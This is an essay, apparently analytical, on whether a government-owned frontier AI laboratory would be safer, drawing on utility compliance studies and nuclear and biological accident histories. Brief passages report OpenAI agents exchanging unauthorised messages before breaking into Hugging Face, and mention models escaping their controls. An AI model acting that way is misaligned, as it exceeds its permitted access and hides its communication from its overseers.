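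Suing the government is difficult too. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue the United States only where Congress has agreed. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for careless acts by federal employees, but not strict liability, punitive damages or claims that arise abroad. It also exempts decisions that involve policy discretion. In 1947 two ships carrying fertiliser exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The government had made the fertiliser and planned its shipment, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims couldn't recover damages, because officials had used their discretion in deciding how to make and handle it. Congress voted to compensate them two years later.

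An agency loses this protection if it breaks a specific written rule. The protection therefore tends to cover the choices that nobody managed to write rules for, and those are the choices that made public ownership attractive. A court might still decide that an engineer who ignored an alarm was careless and wasn't making policy. Hiring a contractor wouldn't necessarily help the victims, since a company that follows the government's precise specifications can often share its immunity. But the Treasury can pay victims far more than any developer could, if Congress chooses to.

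Someone would also have to regulate the project. National Affairs' *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, describes how hard it is for one public agency to change the behaviour of another. A regulator can fine a company, take it to court or close it. If it fines a federal laboratory, money moves from one government account to another, and both agencies answer to the same president, who may want the model finished. California and New York couldn't enforce their AI laws against a federal laboratory unless Congress let them.

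The laboratory's director would also have less freedom than a chief executive. James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, lists three constraints on public managers. They can't distribute the organisation's earnings to its members, can't move staff and money as they think best, and must pursue goals that others set. The first makes it less tempting to rush a launch for profit. Under the second, a director who wanted to move 100 engineers to safety work, as Anthropic decided to do in November, might have to wait for somebody to approve the budget.

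### The argument over nationalisation

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them. That may happen even though their products are useful, because models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. The government would turn the research into national laboratories and run the computing like a public water or power supply, with civil-service pay and nothing extra for investors or executives. Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November, so the condition is a long way from being met.

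The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies now. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act. But the act no longer allows seizures, so his plan would need another law and a way around the constitutional right to compensation. Even Sam Altman said in March that building artificial general intelligence might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

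Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalisation and government stakes, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) makes a property-rights case against Bernie Sanders's claim that the public helped to build AI. It argues that everyone's work draws on earlier work, and that using earlier work creates neither a debt nor a right to govern the result.

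| Premise | Who relies on it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill huge numbers of people, and its owners can't be trusted | Ackerman | Safety |
| One public programme could replace wasteful rival training runs | Schneier and Sanders | Wealth, with an effect on safety |
| Useful services shouldn't vanish because investors lose money | Schneier and Sanders | Wealth |
| AI should answer to voters, not shareholders or advertisers | Schneier and Sanders | Power |
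| AI will destroy white-collar jobs | Ackerman | Wealth |
| State control would slow innovation and help foreign rivals | R Street Institute | Wealth and power |
| Officials come to protect the firms they oversee | R Street Institute | Power, with an effect on safety |
| A government that controls AI could control speech | R Street Institute | Power |
| Companies own what they build | Reason | Wealth and power |

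Ackerman supports the premise that AI is dangerous by citing Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also cites Anthropic's draft bill, which would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. Hubinger's estimate is a reason to stop or slow the work, whoever owns the company. It supports a change of owner only if public managers would refuse risks that private ones accept. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but seizure could easily give the same agencies control of the models.

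The premise about rival runs is more directly relevant to ownership. Schneier and Sanders would limit training according to its harms and benefits to the public, as Pigou's argument recommends. But they would nationalise only two companies, so Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could continue their own runs, and researchers unhappy with civil-service pay could go to work for them. Whether merging all developers into a single project would be safer is a separate question about the concentration of power.

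Thierer's claim about innovation matches the 1997 model, in which a replaceable public employee produces fewer new ideas. He counts slower innovation as a loss. Someone who expects the next AI model to be dangerous may count it as the main benefit of a state-run project, unless safety research slows down just as much.

Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on officials protecting the firms they oversee. Kahn thought that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. He later headed the agency that controlled American air fares and routes, and decided that it could not be fixed and should close. But Kahn was writing about regulators of private companies, so his warning applies to the regulations Thierer prefers as well as to state ownership.

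## Do publicly owned plants obey safety rules better than private ones?

Hart and colleagues' model can support either public or private ownership of a laboratory, and no state runs a frontier laboratory that researchers could study. But American cities and companies have owned the same kinds of power plant, hospital and waterworks for decades under the same federal rules, and inspectors record violations. Several researchers have used such records to compare public and private owners and reached conflicting results, partly because they counted different things.

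### Clean air and clean water

The broadest comparison is Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments*. It covers compliance with the Clean Air Act at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and with the Safe Drinking Water Act at 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. Konisky and Teodoro estimated the effect of ownership after controlling for size, the previous year's violations and penalties, the state, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county.

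| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an air-quality rule during the year | 1 percentage point more often (about 9%) | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 1 percentage point more often (about 20%) | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 0.02 more a year (14%) | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 0.18 more a year (29%) | Yes |
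| Any penalty after an air violation | Less than 1 percentage point less often | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 5 percentage points less often (about 20%) | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less often | No |

In a given year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some air-quality rule. About 5% were high-priority violators, usually because they exceeded pollution limits. A gap of one percentage point is about 9% of the first rate and 20% of the second. The 9% and 20% figures seem to be calculated from a gap rounded to a whole point, so they are rough.

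For water, the percentages probably understate the gap. The model's coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 1.6 times as many health violations as an otherwise identical private one, and about 1.7 times as many monitoring violations. Konisky and Teodoro got lower figures because they divided the gap at a typical Colorado utility by an average well above what the model predicts for that utility. Still, the gap in health violations is only 0.02 a year, or one extra violation every 50 years.

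They explain the pattern by comparing how hard it is to obey a rule with the consequences of breaking it. A filter costs a city as much as it costs a company, but a company can usually charge its customers for it, while a city's manager has to persuade elected politicians to raise water rates. The city also faces milder consequences for breaking the rule, because it has no shareholders to lose and few competitors, and it can ask friendly politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam in violation of the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then exempted the dam.

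A regulator has less reason to punish a public agency than a company because the regulator may lose the appeal, and a fine takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect. In an invented example, a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having one is $4 million. A company with a 30% chance of being fined expects to lose $1.2 million without the filter, so it buys one. A city with a 20% chance expects to lose only $0.8 million, so it doesn't. The city also has a political reason not to buy it, since a rate increase would lose votes.

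This explanation is plausible, but the records show only violations and penalties, not why managers and regulators acted as they did. Of the three gaps in enforcement, only the gap in fines is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, public facilities still did worse, but the difference could be due to chance. They prefer the narrower comparison because a public hospital resembles a private one more than a city incinerator resembles an aluminium smelter. That is reasonable, but it means the air pollution finding rests on two kinds of facility.

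Konisky doesn't think the results make a case for privatisation. He warns that it can bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*). *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) lists privatisation as one possible remedy, alongside subsidies to help public agencies comply, stronger agency leadership and better incentives for regulators.

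### Governments can respond to punishment

Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found that punishing publicly owned plants for water pollution does improve their performance, which is evidence against the idea that fines and orders matter less to public managers. Their study, summarised in KU Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, uses monthly records from six states between 1997 and 2016. It covers 728 private facilities, 1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants.

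In one study, government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private ones showed no significant change. This may be because public managers care about more than money, including their professional reputations. But the study had fewer than half as many private facilities as public ones, so an effect on the private ones would be harder to detect.

The municipal sewage works exceeded their pollution limits more often than the private facilities did, although they reported more diligently. The other government-owned facilities exceeded their limits less often than the private ones. Grouping all the public facilities together would have hidden this difference. A sewage works has to treat whatever a town flushes, even in a rainstorm, while a factory has more control over its waste. Earnhart and Jacobson suspect that the sewage works' violations partly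 reflect conditions their managers can't control.

The study also found that regulators took action against municipal sewage works more often than against private facilities. They paid less attention to other public facilities, which had fewer violations. Regulators therefore seem to have been responding to pollution more than going easy on fellow officials.

### Too few samples

Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, examined every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003. They concluded that ownership generally made no difference to compliance with the Safe Drinking Water Act. Systems had fewer violations where customers or regulators could more easily compare them with other systems. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's own analysis contains several differences between public and private systems, and that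 its results broadly agree with their own after allowing for differences in method.

The findings on monitoring are harder to reconcile. Konisky and Teodoro think failures to take samples or report results are the best sign of how ownership affects a utility, because they depend on its managers, whereas contamination may come from a polluted river. In their data, public utilities have more of these failures than private ones. But *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), which draws on more than two million violation records, finds that public systems have fewer. Both studies find that public systems have more trouble with contamination and treatment.

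Size may explain some of this. Konisky and Teodoro left out utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, and many small private systems belong to places like mobile-home parks, whose owners may not have anyone assigned to test the water. The 2020 paper's more worrying explanation is that private operators skip tests to avoid finding problems that are expensive to fix. A missed sample usually costs little to correct, while contamination may force the owner to rebuild part of the system. According to comments attached to the records, many private systems that missed a required sample never submitted it. If those samples would have shown contamination, private water looks cleaner in the data than it is.

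All three studies also depend on a federal database with poor ownership records. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Environmental Protection Agency neither tells states how to define ownership types nor corrects the entries. Random mistakes would make public and private systems look more alike than they are, which could help explain why Wallsten and Kosec found so little difference between them. Mistakes that are more common among small or badly run systems could bias the results in either direction.

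### When a waterworks changes hands

Following a waterworks before and after a sale avoids some of these problems. Sorensen Montoya used hand-collected data to compare American municipal systems that private companies had bought with similar systems that hadn't been sold. After the sale there were 1.4 fewer violations. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and one limited to contaminants that pose an immediate threat to health fell by 30%. The contaminant indexes are better evidence here than the violation count, since an owner can't lower contamination just by filing its paperwork on time.

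However, towns don't choose at random when to sell. A council with failing pipes and no money has a strong reason to sell, and its system might have improved under any new owner with cash to invest. Comparing it with similar systems that weren't sold helps, but only as far as the data capture why the town sold.

Ownership changed in the opposite direction in late nineteenth-century England, where local councils took over nearly 40% of privately built waterworks. *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?* tracks deaths in more than 600 districts from 1869 to 1910 and finds that these takeovers reduced deaths from typhoid, which spreads through dirty water, by nearly 20%. Deaths from causes unrelated to water didn't change, so a general improvement in health is an unlikely explanation. Legal obstacles and accidental delays also affected when each takeover happened, which makes it less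 likely that councils acted when conditions were already improving.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Konisky and Teodoro | Larger American water utilities, 2010–2013 | Public utilities had more health and monitoring violations |
| Wallsten and Kosec | All American community systems, 1997–2003 | Ownership generally made no difference |
| *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* | Over two million American violation records | Public systems had more contamination but fewer monitoring violations |
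| KU Institute for Policy & Social Research | Facilities discharging wastewater in six states, 1997–2016 | Municipal sewage works polluted more, other public facilities less |
| Sorensen Montoya | American systems before and after a sale to a company | Water got cleaner under private owners |
| *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?* | English districts before and after a council takeover | Typhoid deaths fell under public owners |

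The two studies of ownership changes found opposite effects, but their private owners worked under very different rules. The American companies had to test for dozens of substances and use approved treatments, while the rules for the English companies were far less detailed. This fits Hart and colleagues' argument that a private owner's cost cutting does the most harm when nobody has managed to specify quality. It doesn't prove the argument, since councils may also have been more willing to spend money on pipes and filters, but it is a reason not to apply the modern American results to an industry with few rules.

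### Selling half the reactors

Nuclear power is a closer analogy to frontier AI because an accident could harm people far from the plant. At the end of 1998, electric utilities owned every American power reactor. By 2007, independent companies that sold electricity at market prices owned 48 of the 103 reactors studied in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011). Some politicians feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

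Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, concluded that safety had improved instead. She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period, so that industry-wide improvements cancel out. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.7 at unsold ones, the estimated effect of a sale would be the difference between the two declines, a reduction of 0.2 shutdowns a year.

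Hausman measured safety by fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest, although she describes the estimates as noisy because such events are rare.

Her explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money. At the electricity price Davis and Wolfram use, $60 per megawatt-hour, a two-reactor, 2,000-megawatt plant loses $120,000 of revenue for every hour it is shut, or $2.9 million a day, and saves little on fuel or staff. Under the old rate-of-return regulation, a utility whose reactor broke down ran more expensive plants instead, and its customers paid the difference. A company selling at market prices bears that loss itself, so it has more reason to maintain the reactor properly.

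Other researchers doubt the size of the improvement. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant, and it was indistinguishable from chance when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in the same journal, in *Comment*. The improvement is uncertain if it depends on two years of data, but failing to find it isn't evidence that safety got worse. Hausman's 2011 version claimed more cautiously that safety hadn't deteriorated and had in some cases improved, which is easier to defend.

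Davis and Wolfram also found that automatic emergency shutdowns fell after the sales. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance, but they could rule out an increase of more than 5%. Many of the reactors sold had been in trouble beforehand. Ten reactors were shut for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of those were later sold. Some of them would presumably have recovered under their old owners. Leaving these reactors out barely changed Davis and Wolfram's estimate of a 10% gain in operating efficiency, but that estimate measures electricity output rather than safety.

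These sales don't show that private owners run reactors more safely than the state does, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of that. In American usage, a "public utility" is a company that serves the public, and most of the utilities that gave up reactors already belonged to private investors. One exception was the New York Power Authority, a state agency that sold two reactors in 2000. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the main federal owner of reactors, sold none. Hausman was mostly comparing private companies whose customers paid for outages with private companies that had to bear the cost themselves.

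The finding is therefore more relevant to profit regulation than to nationalisation. A cap on returns might make developers race less, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests, but it could also make them worry less about an accident that takes a profitable system out of service.

### State owners with independent managers

Indian states improved their coal power plants without selling them. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes a study of plants that states had moved from their electricity boards to separate state-owned companies that ran their own affairs. Unplanned outages fell by 25%, and the plants' availability rose by 10%. By comparison, privatising Britain's central electricity company reduced costs by an estimated 5%.

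These figures measure reliability and cost, and a reliable plant can still pollute enough to harm people nearby. But they suggest that giving managers independence can achieve some of what people expect from selling the plant. A government laboratory might similarly benefit if its director could hire staff and move money without waiting for a ministry. That independence could also help the director resist an order to stop a training run.

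### How much of this applies to training runs?

Breaches of air and water rules are common enough to count. Konisky and Teodoro had more than 49,000 yearly records of power plants and hospitals, and about one in nine showed a violation. But the main worry about frontier AI is a disaster that may never have happened before. Suppose private plants have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and public ones a 1 in 2,000 chance. Over 20 years, 100 private plants would have two disasters on average, and 100 public plants would have one. There would still be about a 39% chance that the public plants had at least as many disasters as the private ones. With about five frontier developers, waiting for enough accidents to compare owners isn't realistic.

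Small breaches indicate the risk of disaster only if the same failures cause both. Hausman assumes that her measures rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody can check this directly. The assumption sometimes holds, as when OpenAI's agents left one another unauthorised messages weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had taken the messages seriously. But the assumption can also be badly wrong. BP's managers took a falling rate of everyday injuries as a sign that the company's Texas City refinery was safe, until an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

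Breaches can also only be counted where there are rules to break. No American or European law sets limits for a training run in the way the Safe Drinking Water Act sets limits for arsenic, so a developer can run a dangerous experiment and still have a perfect compliance record. In some ways, private developers today are more like Victorian water companies than modern American ones, which makes the typhoid result more relevant than its age suggests. However, a council could copy a neighbouring town's filters, and nobody yet has an equally dependable way to make a very capable model safe.

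Hausman's explanation doesn't transfer easily to AI either. She stresses that it depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, because otherwise the owner could keep selling electricity after a near miss. An AI developer can decide for itself how long to pause after an incident. She also warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon may skip repairs. Similarly, an AI developer that is running out of money may see little point in protecting profits it doesn't expect to earn. A private developer would have a reason like a reactor owner's to prevent serious breaches if each one automatically meant two months without training.

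Konisky and Teodoro's explanation only partly applies to a government AI project. A small town may break water rules because voters won't pay for a new treatment plant, while a project the president considers vital to national security would probably get the money it asked for. But the project would be much harder to punish. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business for polluting, and an AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a laboratory the Navy relied on.

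Missed water samples suggest that any owner, public or private, could look safer by testing less. A developer that never tests whether a model can escape its controls has no failed test to report, so a regulator that counts failures will rank it above a rival that tested and found a problem. A failure would delay a private owner's sale or embarrass a state laboratory's minister, so either may avoid the test. The regulator would do better to specify the tests, check that the laboratory ran them and punish a missing result at least as severely as a bad one.

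## What happened when states ran dangerous technologies?

Compliance records can't show how an owner handles the kind of disaster people fear from frontier AI. Histories of individual technologies can at least show who knew about a danger, who could have stopped the work and who paid for the damage. In this table, states owned the technology in four cases and private companies owned it in three.

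| Case | Owner | Safety regulator | Who paid | Who knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian reactors, 1954–1974 | Mostly private utilities | A federal agency that also promoted nuclear power | Mostly customers | The agency withheld a study of severe accidents | No public disaster, but Congress abolished the agency |
| US nuclear weapons plants, from 1943 | Federal government | For decades, the agency that owned them | Taxpayers | Neighbours often learned of releases decades later | Widespread contamination |
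| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military | No known outside regulator | Victims, with later state compensation for families | The military didn't tell local doctors | At least 66 deaths from anthrax |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | A state body without real independence | The Soviet Union, its successors and the victims | Engineers had known of a design flaw since 1983 | About 30 early deaths and contamination across Europe |
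| US Navy reactors, from 1955 | Federal government | The reactor programme's own headquarters | Taxpayers | Much of the technical record is secret | No known reactor accident |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utility | An independent federal agency | Customers, insurers, other utilities and governments | A warning never reached the operators | Partial meltdown, with little radiation released |
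| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP and partners | An agency that also collected oil royalties | Mainly BP | BP misled Congress about the size of the leak | 11 deaths and a huge oil spill |

These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Few people write about laboratories where nothing went wrong, and the table cannot include accidents that states successfully hid.

### A regulator that wanted reactors built

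Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. From 1954 the commission also had to promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. Strict safety rules made reactors more expensive, so these two duties could conflict. In 1965 the commission decided not to publish an updated study of what a severe reactor accident could do, and it didn't release the working papers until 1973.

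In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the job of regulating nuclear safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the old commission had made nuclear weapons and both developed and regulated civilian uses. Critics had complained through the 1960s that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. By 1974, the NRC says, supporters of nuclear power also wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. They had good reason, because a regulator that few people trust can't reassure those who live near a reactor.

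The NRC opened on 19 January 1975. The weapons plants and the promotional work went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025) recounts how both the NRC and DOE survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. The separation is still under pressure, because DOE has been authorising some experimental reactors itself since 2025. A Senate committee has urged the department not to circumvent the NRC's licensing powers and wants 30 days' notice before any such agreement, according to the Energy Communities Alliance, which represents towns near DOE sites.

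### The bill for the weapons plants

The 1974 reform left the weapons plants without an outside regulator. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) explains that DOE still generally regulates radiation hazards at its own defence sites.

Secrecy at US nuclear weapons plants kept information from nearby residents as well as from spies. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind found out in 1986. The Department of Energy also claimed that federal hazardous-waste law didn't apply to its weapons plants, until a court disagreed in 1984. In 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor running it, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

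The U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's clean-up liability at $538.6 billion on 30 September 2025, or about $1,600 for each American. A year earlier it was $544.5 billion. The estimate excludes sites that no feasible method can yet clean up. It is also uncertain, because auditors approved the department's accounts except for the clean-up liabilities at four sites, including Hanford, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Waste* (October 2026) gives a possible cost of up to $840 billion.

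Some of this money is for pollution from civilian research, and some is spent because regulators disagree. Outside regulation can waste money when it is unclear who is in charge. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and the states now regulate hazardous chemicals at these sites, but the chemicals and the radioactive material are often in the same tank. Experts who advised GAO think some states have exceeded their authority and added billions of dollars to the cost.

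But much of the contamination dates from the early Cold War, when outsiders had almost no say. An official who saved money on waste storage in 1950 bore none of the cost that taxpayers still face in 2026. Future taxpayers were in the same position as the people living near Pigou's factory, even though the government wasn't seeking a profit.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine and the organisations that designed and inspected it. In this type of reactor, under some conditions, more steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. The emergency stop lowered control rods into the core to absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. But each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part, and when a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs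 neutrons too, so pressing the emergency stop could briefly strengthen the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Engineers discovered the rod problem in 1983 at Ignalina, a similar plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told the other plants that it intended to restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but never did so. On 26 April 1986 Chernobyl's staff began a test of the fourth reactor with nearly all its rods raised. The test was meant to run at 700 megawatts of heat. When the staff couldn't restore the power to that level, they decided on the spot to run it at 200, and the reactor exploded.

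Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators. An international advisory group accepted much of their account in 1986 but revised its view in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, putting more of the blame on the reactor's design and on Soviet safety regulation. Some of the operators' supposed violations, including running the reactor below 700 megawatts, hadn't broken any rule. The group still thought the operators had made serious errors of judgement, and it couldn't say for certain what started the final surge of power.

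The Soviet state had approved the design of the Chernobyl reactor even though it failed to meet many of the state's requirements. The regulator was weak at analysing designs and enforcing rules. Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had happened, or why, in a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. INSAG-7 concludes that a plant under pressure to meet production goals needs a "strong and independent regulatory regime", which the Soviet Union lacked. Soviet managers had no shareholders, but production targets gave them a reason to keep operating.

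A private owner could also have ignored the warning from Ignalina, just as OpenAI ignored the significance of its agents' messages in May 2026. Unlike the state, though, a private owner would not normally have controlled the inspectors.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the bacteria had come through the air from a military microbiology facility.

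They interviewed families, read gravestones and worked out where the patients had been in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they could identify, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the facility. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. In the days before people fell ill, the wind had blown in that direction only on 2 April.

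The military didn't even tell the local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. By the end of that day, at least 21 of the 66 people known to have died were dead. Some of the others might have lived if their doctors had known what to treat from the start. The city put up posters about unsafe meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

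American intelligence found signs of an accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the facility, according to the National Security Archive. Yet when Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, several of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, reportedly said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. He had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak.

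Meselson and colleagues could reconstruct the accident because the people who died had been downwind of it, and the KGB couldn't confiscate that evidence. An AI model that escaped from a secret laboratory might leave no evidence outside the laboratory's own logs.

### Why the US Navy did better

The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955. By its own count, it has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but neither appears to have had a reactor accident. The reactor on one of them, the *Thresher*, probably shut down as the boat was sinking, and the slow restart procedure may have prevented the crew from surfacing. The Navy later shortened the procedure.

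State ownership alone can't explain this record, because the Soviet navy was also state-owned and had fatal reactor accidents. The submarine K-19 lost its reactor cooling in 1961, and several of the men who repaired it died of radiation sickness within weeks. Another submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985 and killed ten people.

People who study the American programme usually give much of the credit to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for more than 30 years. He interviewed prospective officers himself. Crews trained on working reactors on land and had to keep passing examinations. Rickover placed his own representatives in shipyards and laboratories, and they reported directly to him, so bad news didn't have to pass through the people responsible for it. The programme still manages each reactor from design to disposal. Its director normally serves eight years, so one who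 approves a poor design may still be in charge when it fails.

The programme doesn't need licences from the NRC, and its headquarters both writes and enforces the safety rules, which seems to contradict INSAG-7. But the headquarters is separate from the officers who command ships, and a captain in a hurry can't overrule it on reactor safety. Those officers also live within metres of the reactor, which gives them a stronger interest in safety than any fine would.

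The Navy could be cautious partly because its reactors changed slowly. It could use a proven design for decades, while an AI developer that did so would soon fall behind the frontier. The programme has also left some pollution. Defense Daily's *Naval Reactor Office Could Save Billions Partnering With Environmental Office, GAO Says* reports a clean-up liability of $6.5 billion, though that is only about 1% of DOE's total.

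### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the privately owned Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The thick-walled building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radiation, and most studies have found no measurable effect on the health of people living nearby.

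The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but their reactor was running at low power and survived. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned colleagues that this could happen again under worse conditions. The warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The NRC also knew about the Ohio incident, so having an independent regulator didn't prevent the accident. Chernobyl's design made its accident far worse, but in both countries somebody had known about the danger and hadn't told the operators.

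American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine. About every two years, INPO sends a team to inspect and grade each plant, often including staff from other utilities. The utilities' chief executives hear one another's grades, and the industry's insurer charges less for plants that score well. INPO also circulates reports of malfunctions, so that a crew in Pennsylvania learns about a stuck valve at a plant in Ohio.

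The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules and the equipment improved. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. He found that INPO's influence also depended on the NRC. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO had criticised the managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and the company's top two executives left.

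INPO's inspectors and the NRC can both miss safety problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO had inspected the plant without finding the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed it. Outsiders can't easily check INPO's work because it keeps its plant reports confidential.

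The AI companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are starting to create something like INPO, but without an agency like the NRC behind it. They also have more reason to keep secrets from one another. In 1979 most electric utilities had a local monopoly, so they could help a neighbouring company run its plant safely without losing any customers. OpenAI could lose its lead by explaining to Anthropic exactly how an experiment went wrong.

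### Deepwater Horizon

BP and two partners owned the oil well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had misread a test of whether the well was sealed. The job was about six weeks behind schedule, and the rig cost BP around $1 million a day. A presidential commission found that many of the companies' decisions had saved time but increased the risk. This is the kind of cost cutting that Hart and colleagues expect from a private contractor, because much of the harm fell on fishermen, hotel owners and other people with no say over the well.

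The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased out the seabed and collected billions of dollars a year in royalties. It therefore had much the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. After the spill, the government split its jobs among separate agencies.

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the operator of an offshore well had to pay for the whole clean-up, but its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, was capped at $75 million. The cap doesn't apply if the operator is grossly negligent or breaks federal safety rules. BP waived it soon after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, and a judge later found the company grossly negligent. The disaster cost BP about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap. Since then the government has raised the cap only for inflation, to about $168 million.

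BP could pay for the damage, and the liability cap didn't protect it in the end. The threat of having to pay still didn't stop the crew from misreading a test. Liability affects the budgets and schedules that directors set, but it may have little influence on how a tired worker reads a pressure gauge.

Private companies can also be dishonest about accidents. BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was leaking. But pressure from Congress led BP to release video of the leak, and independent scientists could use it to estimate the flow. The people of Sverdlovsk had no legislature that could make the army release information.

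### What went with a good record

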